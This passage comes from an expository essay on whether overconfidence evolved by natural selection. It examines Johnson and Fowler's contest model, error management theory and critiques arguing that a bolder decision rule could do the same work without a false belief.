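| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An overconfident individual earns about 0.19 more than an unbiased one, whether the rival is overconfident or unbiased, so overconfidence spreads from a single individual to the whole population. Everyone then earns 0.52, down from 0.66 when all were unbiased. Nobody gains by becoming unbiased alone, since an unbiased individual among overconfident ones earns only 0.33. Selection favours the bias at every step but leaves the population worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does but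 both would be better off if neither did.

The loss comes from fighting. In the unbiased population, 17% of contests end in a fight, and in another 17% nobody claims the prize. In the overconfident population, somebody always claims it, but 48% of contests end in a fight.

The population would also gain if the prize were more valuable, so the model does not imply that a bias which helps individuals must harm the group. Once *r* is more than about 3.6 times *c*, the prizes that would have gone unclaimed without overconfidence are worth more than the losses from extra fights. If the prize is worth 4, for example, members of the overconfident population average 1.52 and members of the unbiased one 1.49.

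### How valuable the prize has to be

Whether overconfidence spreads depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio, *r/c*. With the two-valued error, it helps to compare three levels of bias. An individual whose bias equals *e* never gives way to a weaker rival, because its overestimate of itself offsets any overestimate of the rival. An individual whose bias equals −*e* never challenges a stronger rival. An unbiased individual sometimes gives way to weaker rivals and sometimes challenges stronger ones.

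Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, give 3/2 as the value of *r/c* above which overconfidence evolves when errors are two-valued. Against somewhat stronger rivals, an underconfident newcomer in an overconfident population avoids half the contests its neighbours would enter. It saves *c* each time, because a stronger rival always turns up. Against somewhat weaker rivals, it also gives up half the contests, which would have been worth *r* − *c*/2 each on average, because a weaker rival turns up half the time. The two situations are equally common, so the newcomer does worse if *r* − *c*/2 is more than *c*, or *r/c* is above 3/2. An unbiased newcomer does worse too, so the population stays overconfident.

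At the other extreme, members of an underconfident population never fight, since a weaker individual never challenges a stronger one. An overconfident newcomer would take more prizes from weaker rivals, who never resist, but it would also challenge stronger rivals and lose to those that contest the prize. Its losses outweigh its gains if *r/c* is below 1/3, so an underconfident population is stable at such low ratios.

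When the prize's value (*r*) is between 1/3 and 3/2 times what each contestant loses by fighting (*c*), overconfident and underconfident individuals can each invade a population of the other type. A mixture of the two can persist, in which the overconfident share is (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*). If *r* equals *c*, two-thirds of the population is overconfident.

Unbiased populations can also survive in part of this middle range. With an error of 1 and normally distributed differences in strength, an unbiased population can resist invasion by both biased types if *r/c* is between about 0.56 and 0.90. But the mixture of biased types is also stable there, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Above 0.90, overconfident individuals can invade an unbiased population, but they cannot exclude underconfident individuals entirely until the ratio reaches 3/2.

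Accuracy does even less well when errors are normally distributed. Overconfidence then evolves above a ratio of about 0.7, according to Johnson and colleagues, and an unbiased population is stable at only one ratio. Normal errors make fitness change smoothly with bias, so a slight bias in one direction or the other will increase fitness unless the extra prizes gained by being slightly bolder exactly balance the extra fights.

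The bias that selection favours may be small enough to leave beliefs nearly accurate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the prize equals the cost, the stable bias is only about 0.2, or a fifth of the typical difference in strength between two contestants. It rises to about 0.65 when the prize is worth twice the cost. A population near the balancing ratio would be biased, but hard to distinguish in practice from an accurate one.

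### Uncertainty, unequal costs and a third contestant

If contestants could see each other's strength perfectly, overconfidence would be useless. An unbiased individual would claim a resource exactly when it was stronger than its rival, while an overconfident one would also challenge slightly stronger rivals, which would be sure to claim the resource too and win the fight.

The favoured bias grows with uncertainty. With two-valued errors and a ratio above 3/2, the bias always equals *e*, so doubling the error doubles the bias. With normal errors and a prize worth twice the cost, the stable bias rises from about 0.65 to about 1.8 when the standard deviation of the error rises from 1 to 2. Uncertainty also helps overconfidence get started. An overconfident newcomer can invade an unbiased population above a ratio of about 1.3 if the two-valued error is 0.5, but above only 0.55 if the error is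 2. Large errors make people give way to more of the rivals they could beat, whereas the extra fights caused by the bias are against exceptionally strong rivals, who are rare.

Johnson and Fowler also consider contests in which winners and losers pay different costs. With two-valued errors, the condition for a stable overconfident population becomes

r > loser's cost + ½ × winner's cost.

The harm a fight does to the loser matters more than the harm it does to the winner, because an overconfident individual that challenges a stronger rival always fights and loses, while one that stands up to a weaker rival has to fight only half the time. If losing does 3 units of harm and winning does 1, the prize must be worth more than 3.5 units for overconfidence to be an advantage. If the two amounts are swapped, 2.5 is enough. Overconfidence should therefore be less common where losers are often killed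 or crippled than where both sides mainly lose time and energy.

Another extension adds a third contestant. This makes little difference, at least when the strongest claimant wins, everyone in a fight loses *c*, and two-valued errors are much larger than real differences in strength. An unbiased individual then claims only when both rivals look weaker, which happens a quarter of the time. Nobody claims the prize in 42% of contests, compared with 25% when there are two contestants, so overconfidence can invade at a slightly lower ratio, 0.47 instead of 0.50. Once everyone is overconfident, however, there are more fights, and the ratio must be above about 1.6 instead of 1.5 to keep out the underconfident.

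### Hawks, Doves and wasted prizes

The Hawk–Dove game is a limiting case of this contest, because Hawks and Doves act without judging each other's strength. As perception errors become very large, a contestant's impression of its rival contains almost no information, and its bias determines only how often it claims the resource. A contestant with an enormous positive bias always claims, like a Hawk, and one with an enormous negative bias never does, like a Dove.

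The remaining difference is that two Doves share the prize in the standard game, while two individuals who hold back in Johnson and Fowler's contest get nothing. If Doves got nothing from meeting each other in the earlier Hawk–Dove example, the share of Hawks would rise from half to two-thirds.

More generally, the share of contestants who claim in this limit settles at *r*/(*r*/2 + *c*), or at 100% if the prize *r* is at least twice the cost *c*. Unbiased individuals claim half the time, because a rival is as likely to look weaker as stronger. This matches the stable share only if *r/c* is 2/3, which is close to the 0.7 that Johnson and colleagues report for normal errors.

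The assumption that unclaimed prizes are wasted suits opportunities that soon disappear, such as prey that will escape if nobody chases it. It suits a fruit tree less well, because two animals that avoid each other today can both come back tomorrow. If hesitant contestants shared the prize equally, the ratio needed for a stable overconfident population with two-valued errors would rise from 3/2 to 2, which would put the population in the worked example exactly on the boundary. Overconfidence could still evolve, but it would need more valuable prizes or less damaging fights.

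### A short cut to the right decision

In *Evolution*, a comment *Nature* published alongside Johnson and Fowler's 2011 paper, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) accept the main result, that a biased view of oneself can lead to the right decision when an accurate view would not. They contrast this with the older idea that people believe in themselves in order to persuade others. In that account, the esteem people gain from others makes up for their bad decisions, while in Johnson and Fowler's model the bias improves the decisions themselves.

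Van Veelen and Nowak have a reservation about the rule Johnson and Fowler use for deciding whether to claim a resource. Economists could analyse the same contest by assuming both sides understand the situation and correctly anticipate how likely the other is to claim. Van Veelen and Nowak describe Johnson and Fowler's combination of a simple rule and a bias as a short cut to the right decision. Fighting only when you think you are stronger is too cautious if the prize is valuable, and overestimating your strength corrects for this. If fighting is very harmful, the same rule is too bold, and you do better by underestimating yourself.

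They also suggest that overconfidence could spread even if it lowers the average payoff. People who think they are good at roulette play more and lose money on average, but the biggest winners will also be people who played a lot. If only the biggest winners leave descendants, those descendants will come from gamblers. This could apply where a few males father most of the young. In Johnson and Fowler's mechanism, by contrast, overconfidence spreads because overconfident individuals earn more on average.

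### Would losing teach them?

Individuals in the model keep the same bias for life, however many fights they lose. This assumption is more realistic than it may seem, because it would be hard for them to learn about their own strength from these contests.

Individuals cannot detect overconfidence by counting their losses. Every fight has one winner and one loser, so members of unbiased and overconfident populations alike lose half their fights. Checking whether they had been too hopeful would not be enough either. In the unbiased population of the worked example, a fight happens only when both individuals have underrated each other, so each finds that it overestimated its advantage by 1. In the overconfident population, the average overestimate among fighters is 1.5. To discover its bias, an individual would have to know how large an overestimate to expect from an unbiased fighter. Moore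 and Healy's students did not improve even though they had full results after every quiz, which suggests that people are not especially good at this sort of correction.

Information from other people might have more effect. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) simulates players who compete with their neighbours in a network and copy those who do well. Overconfidence raises a player's opinion of itself, while bluffing makes it look stronger to others. When two players claim the same prize, they fight, which reveals their real abilities. Players exposed as exaggerating may then adopt the lowest levels of overconfidence and bluffing in the population.

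Without this penalty, high overconfidence and heavy bluffing took over. When the penalty was certain and players were strongly inclined to fight, overconfidence almost died out at every benefit-to-cost ratio Li and colleagues tried. When players were so cautious that they rarely fought, overconfidence and bluffing were seldom exposed, and both became common.

Li and colleagues imposed the correction as a social sanction instead of letting players work it out for themselves, so these simulations are not direct evidence about learning. But they show that Johnson and Fowler's result depends on fights not changing people's self-image. One of the model's predictions also looks doubtful for humans. In the simulations, abler players became more overconfident than less able ones because they had less to fear from a fight. In the experiment by Benoît and colleagues, students of middling ability overrated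 their chances the most, while the top students were accurate. However, a logic quiz is a poor substitute for a fight, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

### One bias for every contest

The model also assumes that an individual's bias is the same in every contest, whatever is at stake. If stakes vary, a fixed bias has to suit the average contest, and a few very costly contests can change the result. Suppose the prize is always worth 2 and fighting usually costs 1, but in one contest out of ten it costs 6. The average cost is then 1.5, and the ratio of average benefit to average cost is 1.33. This is below 3/2, so with two-valued errors underconfident individuals can invade. In the contests where fighting costs 6, members of an overconfident population lose 1.86 on average, while an individual that stayed out would lose nothing. An individual that was bold when the cost was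 low and cautious when it was high would do better than one with any fixed bias.

Animals adjust their risk-taking in this way. Johnson and colleagues mention small birds that forage more riskily towards the end of the day, when they urgently need energy to survive the night. This behaviour shows that an animal does not need a large brain to respond to changing stakes, though it does not show whether the birds' beliefs change or only their willingness to take risks.

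Johnson and colleagues argue that a built-in bias may still have advantages over calculation. People often cannot track how likely or how harmful their mistakes are, and working out the best response takes effort and introduces new errors. A bias may be faster, take less effort and evolve more easily from existing mental mechanisms. Selection might also leave a bias in place because every small step towards a better system would at first reduce fitness. These are reasonable possibilities, but Johnson and Fowler's model does not test them. In the model, thinking does not reduce fitness and no contestant can weigh *r* against *c*, so biased individuals never compete with one that can.

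A fixed bias could also outlast the conditions that favoured it. Speaking to Dell'Amore for *Evolution of Narcissism* (2011), Johnson compared overconfidence with the taste for high-calorie food, which was useful when calories were scarce. He suggested that a strategy that worked in small-scale societies may go wrong in decisions such as whether to invade a distant country. That would explain how a useful bias could now cause disasters, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the ratio that matters is the one our ancestors faced, which nobody has measured.

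Overconfidence might also do harm that the model leaves out. A fighter who overrates himself may choose the wrong tactics as well as the wrong opponents. In Gannon and Zhang's version of the contest, overconfident players die out if the harm from fighting increases with the square of a player's error in judging himself. Gannon and Zhang do not show that the harm increases this way in real contests, but some such penalty seems likely wherever people have to plan a contest as well as enter it.

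### A rule that leaves out the stakes

The most important assumption is that individuals claim a resource only when they think they would win a fight for it. Johnson illustrated his theory to Dell'Amore with the example of an island whose oil is worth $100 billion and would take a war costing $10 billion to win. He said overconfidence would be the best strategy there. But if the other side were certain to fight, a government that simply compared the two figures would find the war profitable with any chance of winning above 10%, so it would have no need to overestimate its strength. Overconfidence would benefit only a government that refused to fight unless it expected to win.

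Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, makes this criticism in general terms. Johnson and Fowler take the decision rule and the available information as given and ask how bias could adapt the rule to the environment. Castellano prefers to start from the best possible decision and look for a rule that an animal could use to approximate it. If rules can evolve too, then in a model that holds the rule constant and lets only self-belief change, any available improvement will be attributed to self-belief.

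Beliefs other than self-belief could also make animals bolder. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a simulation in which animals could misjudge the value of food instead of their own strength. Selection favoured those that overestimated it, either always or when they were hungry, and never favoured underestimating it. The researchers accept that this may be only because overestimation made the animals more likely to enter contests, but reply that something has to influence the decision to fight in any such model. That is fair, but the same point applies to Johnson and Fowler's model. Both results show that selection can favour greater boldness, but each team chose in advance which belief would produce it.

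Gannon and Zhang's model shows what happens when players do take the stakes into account. Two players of equal ability decide whether to fight, weighing the prize against the cost, but they may disagree about their chances. If players cannot see how confident their rivals are, the share who fight settles at the point where fighting and staying out pay the same. With a prize of 3 and a cost of 2, this share is six-sevenths. Rational and overconfident players then earn equal amounts. (The result is different if they can see each other's confidence.)

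Gannon and Zhang conclude that most players will be overconfident, because those who always fight must believe their chance of winning is above one half. But the condition determines only how many people fight. A population of accurate players who each fought six-sevenths of the time would also satisfy it. Once players can weigh the prize against the cost, overconfidence that nobody can see may survive, but it no longer has an advantage.

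Van Veelen and Nowak suggest two ways a brain could produce the winning behaviour when fighting does little harm. A person might fight only when he thinks he is stronger, but overestimate his strength. Or he might judge his strength accurately and be willing to fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. Both would make the same claims and win the same prizes, so selection in this contest would not favour one over the other. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise insist on separating biased beliefs from biased behaviour. Johnson and Fowler's model gives a good reason for contestants to be bold, but does not by itself show that they should overestimate their strength.

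## Why a false belief rather than a bolder decision rule?

The objection that bold behaviour does not require a false belief applies to Johnson and Fowler's contest explanation and to a wider family of theories in which a bias helps people avoid the more harmful of two mistakes.

Suppose success in some venture adds 9 to fitness and failure subtracts 1. If the chance of success is *p*, trying changes fitness by 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1, on average, which is a gain whenever the chance is above 10%. Someone who tries only when success seems more likely than not would pass up ventures with a 20% chance, even though ten attempts at them would bring two successes and eight failures on average, a net gain of 10.

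One remedy is to overestimate his chances. If he multiplies the odds by nine, a 10% chance feels like 50% and a 20% chance like 69%, so he now tries whenever he should. The other remedy is to keep his estimates accurate and try whenever the chance is above 10%. Both lead him to the same ventures, but the false belief is useful only if his decision rule is too cautious. If he multiplied the odds by nine and also acted on anything that seemed better than 10%, he would try ventures with only a 2% chance of success and lose 0.8 on each on average.

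### Error management

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed *error management theory*, the idea that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than another in our evolutionary past, selection will have favoured people who tended to make the less harmful one. Their first examples came from courtship. A man who fails to notice a woman's interest may lose a chance to have children, while a man who imagines it loses a little time, so they expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest. A woman who trusts a man too readily may have to raise a child alone, so they expected women to underestimate men's commitment. They reported evidence of both tendencies.

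Haselton and Nettle express the theory mathematically in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). In one example, an animal sees a long, thin object in the grass. One in ten of these objects is a snake, and the rest are sticks. Retreating from a stick reduces the animal's fitness by 1 unit, and ignoring a snake reduces it by 50. The animal should retreat even if a stick is five times more likely than a snake to look the way this object does. Because snakes are also rarer than sticks, the chance that the object is a snake is then only about 2%. Haselton and Nettle apply the same reasoning to positive illusions, arguing that an inflated belief in one's chances is better than an accurate one when failure would do little harm compared with the benefit of success.

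The calculation shows when the animal should retreat, but not what it should believe. The animal could retreat while correctly judging that the object is almost certainly a stick. Haselton and Nettle can call the result a belief because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". This definition is so broad that buying fire insurance comes close to counting as believing that your house will burn down.

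McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. People have a *behavioural bias* if they make one kind of mistake more often than the other, and a *cognitive bias* if their beliefs differ systematically from those a Bayesian would form from the same evidence. McKay and Efferson imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar, where rejection matters so little to him that a 1% chance of success makes an approach worthwhile. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach all of them and 98% will turn him down. His behaviour looks wildly optimistic even though he estimates his chances correctly.

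If one mistake is *z* times as harmful as the other, and choices contain no random noise, an accurate person should guard against the more harmful mistake whenever the chance of it is above 1/(1 + *z*). This threshold is 50% when the mistakes are equally harmful, 33% when one is twice as harmful, and 10% when one is nine times as harmful, as in the venture above. The threshold falls fastest at first, so even a modest difference in harm can make an accurate person's behaviour very lopsided.

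McKay and Efferson accept that a cognitive bias could still be useful, but only if some constraint stops the brain from combining an accurate belief with the best behaviour. Haselton and Nettle leave out this assumption. For example, people tend to hear an approaching object as arriving sooner than it will. Haselton and Nettle suggest that this evolved because it is safer to be ready too early than too late. But it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early, so the false estimate is an advantage only if the brain can't do both.

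### An accurate claimant among overconfident ones

The same test applies to Johnson and Fowler's contest. In an overconfident population, everyone's bias equals the perception error, *e*, so each individual claims the prize unless its rival looks stronger by more than *e*. Suppose a newcomer knows its own strength exactly and can work out what a claim is worth.

Suppose the rival looks stronger by 0.5, and the newcomer knows that this impression is off by 1 in one direction or the other. The newcomer must then be either 0.5 stronger than the rival or 1.5 weaker. The rival also misjudges the newcomer by 1 in either direction, so there are four cases.

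| Newcomer's real position | How it looks to the rival | What the rival does | Newcomer's payoff from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.5 | Too strong | Stays away | *r* |
| Ahead by 0.5 | Too weak | Claims and loses | *r* − *c* |
| Behind by 1.5 | Too strong | Claims and wins | −*c* |
| Behind by 1.5 | Too weak | Claims and wins | −*c* |

If the four cases are equally likely, claiming is worth

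*r*/2 − 3*c*/4

on average. This is positive exactly when *r/c* is above 3/2, the same ratio above which the overconfident population is stable. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 1, claiming is worth 0.25 and staying out is worth nothing, so the newcomer claims just as its overconfident neighbours do. It does so while knowing that it may well be the weaker of the two. The same four outcomes arise whenever the rival looks stronger by less than *e*. If the rival looks stronger by more than that, the newcomer is sure to be weaker and the rival is sure to claim, so both the newcomer and an overconfident individual would stay out.

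Treating the cases as equally likely is the least favourable assumption for a newcomer that seems slightly weaker, because small differences in strength are more common than large ones. If these differences follow the bell curve used earlier, the newcomer is 2.7 times as likely to be ahead by 0.5 as behind by 1.5, and claiming is worth about 0.83. The value falls to 0.25 only as the apparent difference shrinks to zero.

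Johnson and Fowler make nearly the same calculation in their supplement, but give the result as *r*/4 − 3*c*/4 because they mistakenly count the second row of the table as a defeat. Their figure implies that the claim would lose fitness on average unless the prize were worth more than three times the cost, so at lower ratios only a risk-seeking individual would imitate the overconfident type. With the correct figure, an individual that maximises its average payoff will make these claims throughout the range where overconfidence is stable.

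When errors have only one possible size, an accurate newcomer can do better than its overconfident neighbours. Suppose the rival looks weaker by 0.9. The newcomer is then either ahead by 1.9 or behind by 0.1, and being behind is about six times as likely. An overconfident rival that is slightly stronger always claims, so the newcomer should stay out, whereas an overconfident individual would claim. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 1, a newcomer that took this into account would average about 0.60 per contest, compared with 0.52 for everyone else.

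This extra advantage arises only when perception errors can take just two values. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the weaker a rival looks, the weaker it probably is, so the accurate newcomer's best plan is to claim whenever the rival looks weaker than a certain cut-off. The stable level of overconfidence produces exactly the same cut-off, so the newcomer makes the same claims as the others and earns the same amount, and selection in the contest cannot favour either.

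### Other beliefs with the same effect

Observers cannot easily tell which belief produced a bold choice. In a second model, McKay and Efferson let a person's choice depend on three things: how likely success seems, how much worse one mistake seems than the other, and how sure the person is that one is worse. Raising any of these makes the person bolder, and a large increase in one can outweigh a fall in another. Someone could therefore underrate his chances and still be too bold. If he thought the venture above had only a 5% chance of success, but valued success at 30 instead of 9, he would still go ahead.

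*Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a simulation in which selection favoured animals that overvalued food. Food items were worth between 0 and 100 units, and each animal was willing to fight for an item it thought was worth more than 50. In 360 runs that began with equal numbers of seven types, animals that always overestimated food's value took over in 269, and those that overestimated it when hungry took over in the other 91. When either type started as 1% of an otherwise accurate population, it still took over in at least 30% of runs at each setting.

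An animal that overestimates food by a quarter will fight for anything worth more than 40, because 40 looks like 50. An accurate animal with a cut-off of 40 would get into the same fights, but the simulation required all accurate animals to use a cut-off of 50. The results suggest that 50 was too high, and that the animals could lower their cut-off only by misjudging food.

### When the belief itself has to do the work

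McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection might have favoured for their own sake, and they rejected most of the candidates. One of their requirements is that the belief must provide a benefit that a policy about how to act could not. For example, people look both ways before crossing a road even when they are nearly sure it is empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would bet that there was none. They look because looking takes almost no effort and being hit by a car is terrible, not because they falsely believe a car is coming.

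The other requirement is that the benefit come from the false belief itself, not just from the system that produced it. An oversensitive smoke alarm is worth having because it catches every fire, but nobody gains when burnt toast sets it off. An alarm that caught every fire and ignored toast would be better. Similarly, a person's general optimism might benefit them overall even though each failed attempt it led to was a loss.

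By this standard, some of Dennett's earlier reasoning would need more support. In 1987 he suggested that an animal might do well to believe, falsely, that it could not beat certain rivals, since this would protect it on bad days and against lucky blows. This case for underconfidence has the same weakness as the case for overconfidence, because the animal could instead judge its rivals correctly and avoid close fights.

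The mind may also learn to correct for a constant bias. People who wear distorting lenses are clumsy at first but act almost normally within days. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast to hurry its owner out of bed, a trick that would fail once the owner noticed. If someone always overestimated his strength by the same amount, whatever part of his brain chose his fights might learn to allow for it. The bias could last only if that part had little memory of where the estimate came from or little ability to adjust how much it relied on the estimate. McKay and Dennett think some sensory systems do work this way.

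McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions as candidates for adaptive false beliefs. Their best evidence concerns health. In a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. In other studies, people with inflated self-images had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and their hearts recovered faster after stress. If a hopeful belief protects the body by reducing stress, a bolder decision rule would not provide the same benefit.

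But these are correlations, and a man who felt his health failing in ways the questionnaires missed might have been both more resigned and closer to death. McKay and Dennett also argue that people look after their families better if they overrate them. In the studies they cite, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner, and 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Svenson's survey of drivers produced the same kind of figures, and Benoît and Dubra showed that such figures need not involve any mistake. People also choose their partners, and may well choose people with the qualities they value most.

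Even if McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, their argument does not support the contest explanation. A fighter's inflated view of his own strength fails their first requirement, because a fighter who judged his strength accurately but followed a bolder decision rule would claim the same prizes. Overconfidence would have to help in some other way, perhaps by affecting the fighter's health or how hard he tries.

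### Is a false belief easier to evolve?

Supporters of the contest explanation reply that the bolder rule may not have been available. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated what each claim was worth, but count this as an advantage of overconfidence. To do the calculation, an individual would have to know the value of the prize, the cost of a fight, the distribution of errors, its own chance of winning and the chance that its rival would claim. An overconfident individual only has to compare its own strength with its rival's. Johnson and colleagues add the points described earlier: overconfidence is faster, takes less effort and uses existing mental mechanisms, and there may have been no gradual path to anything better.

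These arguments compare a bias with a full calculation, but an accurate individual doesn't need to calculate anything during a contest. An overconfident individual claims if

own strength + *k* > rival's apparent strength,

and an accurate one with a bolder rule claims if

own strength > rival's apparent strength − *k*.

The two conditions are the same. Each requires one comparison and one inherited number, so neither should be quicker or take more brain power. Selection could adjust the number in small steps in either case, and the same step would have the same effect on fitness, so selection could reach the bolder rule as gradually as it could reach overconfidence.

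The remaining argument concerns what the brain already has. Perhaps our ancestors' tendency to fight only when they expected to win was fixed, while their opinion of themselves could easily rise. A single change in self-opinion might also have corrected too much caution in many activities at once, when each would otherwise have needed its own change. But this broad effect could just as easily be a disadvantage. Someone who is bold in disputes because he overrates his strength may also try to swim a river that is too wide for him. A bolder rule for disputes would not have this side effect.

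Johnson and colleagues offer weak evidence for constraints. They cite neuroscience research on how people stay optimistic after bad news, and they quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's conclusion that man "is not Bayesian at all". Both give reason to think that people's beliefs are inaccurate, but neither shows that our ancestors were unable to evolve a bolder rule, or that a false belief had fewer drawbacks for them than a bolder rule would have had.

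McKay and Efferson consider two possible constraints. The first is that the brain may use the same general machinery for many tasks, so improving its judgment in one might make it worse in another. But evolutionary psychologists, the main supporters of error management theory, usually think of the mind as a set of specialised systems, and selection should be able to improve one of these without making the others worse. The second is that the circuits needed for accurate inference may use too much energy. McKay and Efferson leave both possibilities for others to investigate.

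Marshall and colleagues also think that a theory of cognitive bias may have to explain how the constraints evolved. They distinguish cognitive biases from *outcome biases*, which are departures from the best behaviour and so failures by definition. A cognitive bias, however, can be part of the best available design if the mechanism that turns beliefs into actions is imperfect. Overconfidence could therefore be useful, but anyone proposing this should be able to say which mechanism is imperfect and why selection did not repair it. So far, proponents of the contest explanation have mostly assumed the answer.

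### Changing the stakes without changing the odds

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reported an experiment on how readily people adjust their choices when one mistake becomes more expensive. In Zurich, 670 people played 100 rounds in groups of about 34. In each round, a hidden die roll set the colour to red with probability 1/3 or blue with probability 2/3. Each player then received a private hint that was right 60% of the time, and guessed the colour.

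In half of the conditions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the others, the stakes stayed at 3 francs when the state was blue but rose to 6 when it was red. Doubling the stakes for red raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Players made more mistakes when the state was blue, as it usually was, and fewer when it was red.

Players with perfectly accurate beliefs would have shifted by a similar amount. The probability of red is about 43% after a red hint and 25% after a blue one. With equal stakes, red is worth guessing only above 50%, so an accurate player who saw only his own hints would never guess it. With unequal stakes, the threshold falls to 33%, and he should guess red after every red hint. Red hints appear about 47% of the time, so his share of red guesses would rise from zero to 47%. The real players' share rose by 42 percentage points.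 They guessed red somewhat more often than an accurate player would under both sets of stakes, so they did not calculate perfectly, but they did not need a new false belief to respond to the new stakes.

Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a cognitive bias. Some researchers think that people evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events because overlooking an enemy was more dangerous than imagining one. In half the conditions, the instructions therefore described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" would hand out. This had no detectable effect, but the test was not very sensitive. With equal stakes and no view of other people's guesses, the estimated effect was an increase of 3 percentage points in red guesses, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 points fewer to 6.5 points more. The wording may also have been too weak to make anyone suspect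 a hidden agent. The experiment did not test overconfidence, since the players' own abilities had nothing to do with the colour.

A model in the same paper shows more clearly when a cognitive bias can persist despite evidence. Suppose the true state is blue rather than red, and people think each hint about it is right 60% of the time. If a bias reduces the share of hints they see as blue from 60% to 40%, they will become more and more convinced that the state is red. But if they think hints are right 90% of the time, and the bias reduces the share they see as blue from 90% to 80%, their beliefs will still move towards the truth unless they were already nearly sure of blue. People who misread their victories and defeats in this way could therefore stay overconfident where results are a weak guide to ability, but would find it harder where results are clear.

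Mistakes can also become common in a group without any such bias. When missing red carried a larger penalty and players could see earlier guesses, they tended to follow one another, so guesses within a group became more alike. In the model, some groups of unbiased people settle on the wrong colour in this way. A shared mistake is therefore no better evidence of a false belief than one person's bold choice.

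### Are people optimistic where it would pay?

If optimism evolved to manage errors, people should be most optimistic when they lose little by trying and gain a lot by succeeding. In *Born to be Biased?*, Jefferson (2017) compares this prediction with research on *unrealistic optimism*, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events in one's own life and underestimate the chance of bad ones. She agrees with McKay and Efferson that a realist could make the same choices as an optimist, but suggests that optimism may make reasonable risks emotionally easier to take.

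Her main objection is that researchers usually measure what people expect but not what they do about it. An animal that mistakes a stick for a snake will move away. But someone who thinks he is unlikely to be mugged might avoid dark streets, or might walk down them because he feels safe. Whether his optimism helps him depends on which he does. Optimism might also result from a plan rather than cause it, as when someone expects to stay safe because he has already decided to take a taxi.

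Studies of behaviour have had mixed results. During an influenza outbreak at a college, students who were unrealistically optimistic about catching it were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. Error management predicts the reverse, since handwashing is an easy way to avoid serious harm. In a study of HIV-positive men, optimism about AIDS did go along with healthier behaviour, though Jefferson has doubts about how the study measured optimism. Haselton and Nettle explain such cases by proposing that people are optimistic about how well their healthy habits will work, but the influenza study suggests that some people are instead optimistic that they can do without those habits.

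Optimism can also make failure more damaging. A founder who is sure that his business will succeed may put in more money each year, so a venture that needed little money at first could ruin him if it fails. Jefferson accepts that a few large losses would not refute the theory, because it depends on the average effect. But nobody has measured the average effect on survival and reproduction, so the theory is hard to confirm or refute.

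The factors known to change people's optimism have little to do with costs and benefits. People are more optimistic about avoiding a misfortune if they can easily picture the sort of person it happens to, such as an overweight smoker having a heart attack, and think they are different from that person. Their optimism also depends on how common they believe the event to be. Jefferson found no convincing evidence that optimism rises when the stakes favour taking a chance.

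Her criticisms weaken Haselton and Nettle's broad theory more than Johnson and Fowler's narrower one. In the contest, overconfidence always leads to a definite action, claiming the prize, and the costs and benefits are clear. Thinking that one is unlikely to catch influenza is also quite different from thinking that one could beat a particular rival.

But the breadth of Haselton and Nettle's theory creates a problem. They suggest that people can identify where success is rewarded in their own society, whether in hunting or at college, and become optimistic about that. People who can do this already have the information they need to act more boldly in those areas, so it is not clear why they would also need to deceive themselves.

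People also make less optimistic predictions when they expect to have to justify them. They may only be giving more modest answers to avoid embarrassment. But if their beliefs do change, they must have been capable of a more accurate view already, which makes it harder to argue that the brain is overconfident because it could not do any better.

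## Does overconfidence pay by changing what rivals do?

The argument for a bolder decision rule rather than a false belief depends on the assumption that rivals do not respond to what a person believes. In Johnson and Fowler's model they cannot, because nobody perceives anyone else's bias. But an opponent who knows that someone is too sure of himself to back down has a reason to back down first. The opponent would have less reason to do so if that person were following a bold rule he could drop at any moment.

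### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) worked out the logic for disputes in which each side would rather give way than have no agreement. He argued, without mentioning overconfidence, that the side that visibly cannot give way has the advantage.

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows this and prefers selling at $16,000 to no sale, she does best to accept that price.

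The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot escape it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The tactic is also dangerous, because if the seller has already bound herself in the same way to accept no less than $19,000, they lose a sale that would have benefited both.

An overconfident buyer does not need the bet, because if he wrongly believes he could find an equally good house for $16,000, he will sincerely refuse to pay more. Schelling says that a clever negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. He adds that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

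### Two people fishing the same lake

Heifetz and colleagues put this idea into an evolutionary model. Their main example concerns two people who each choose how much effort to make, and it could describe two people fishing the same lake. If one fishes for *x* hours and the other for *y*, the first one's payoff is

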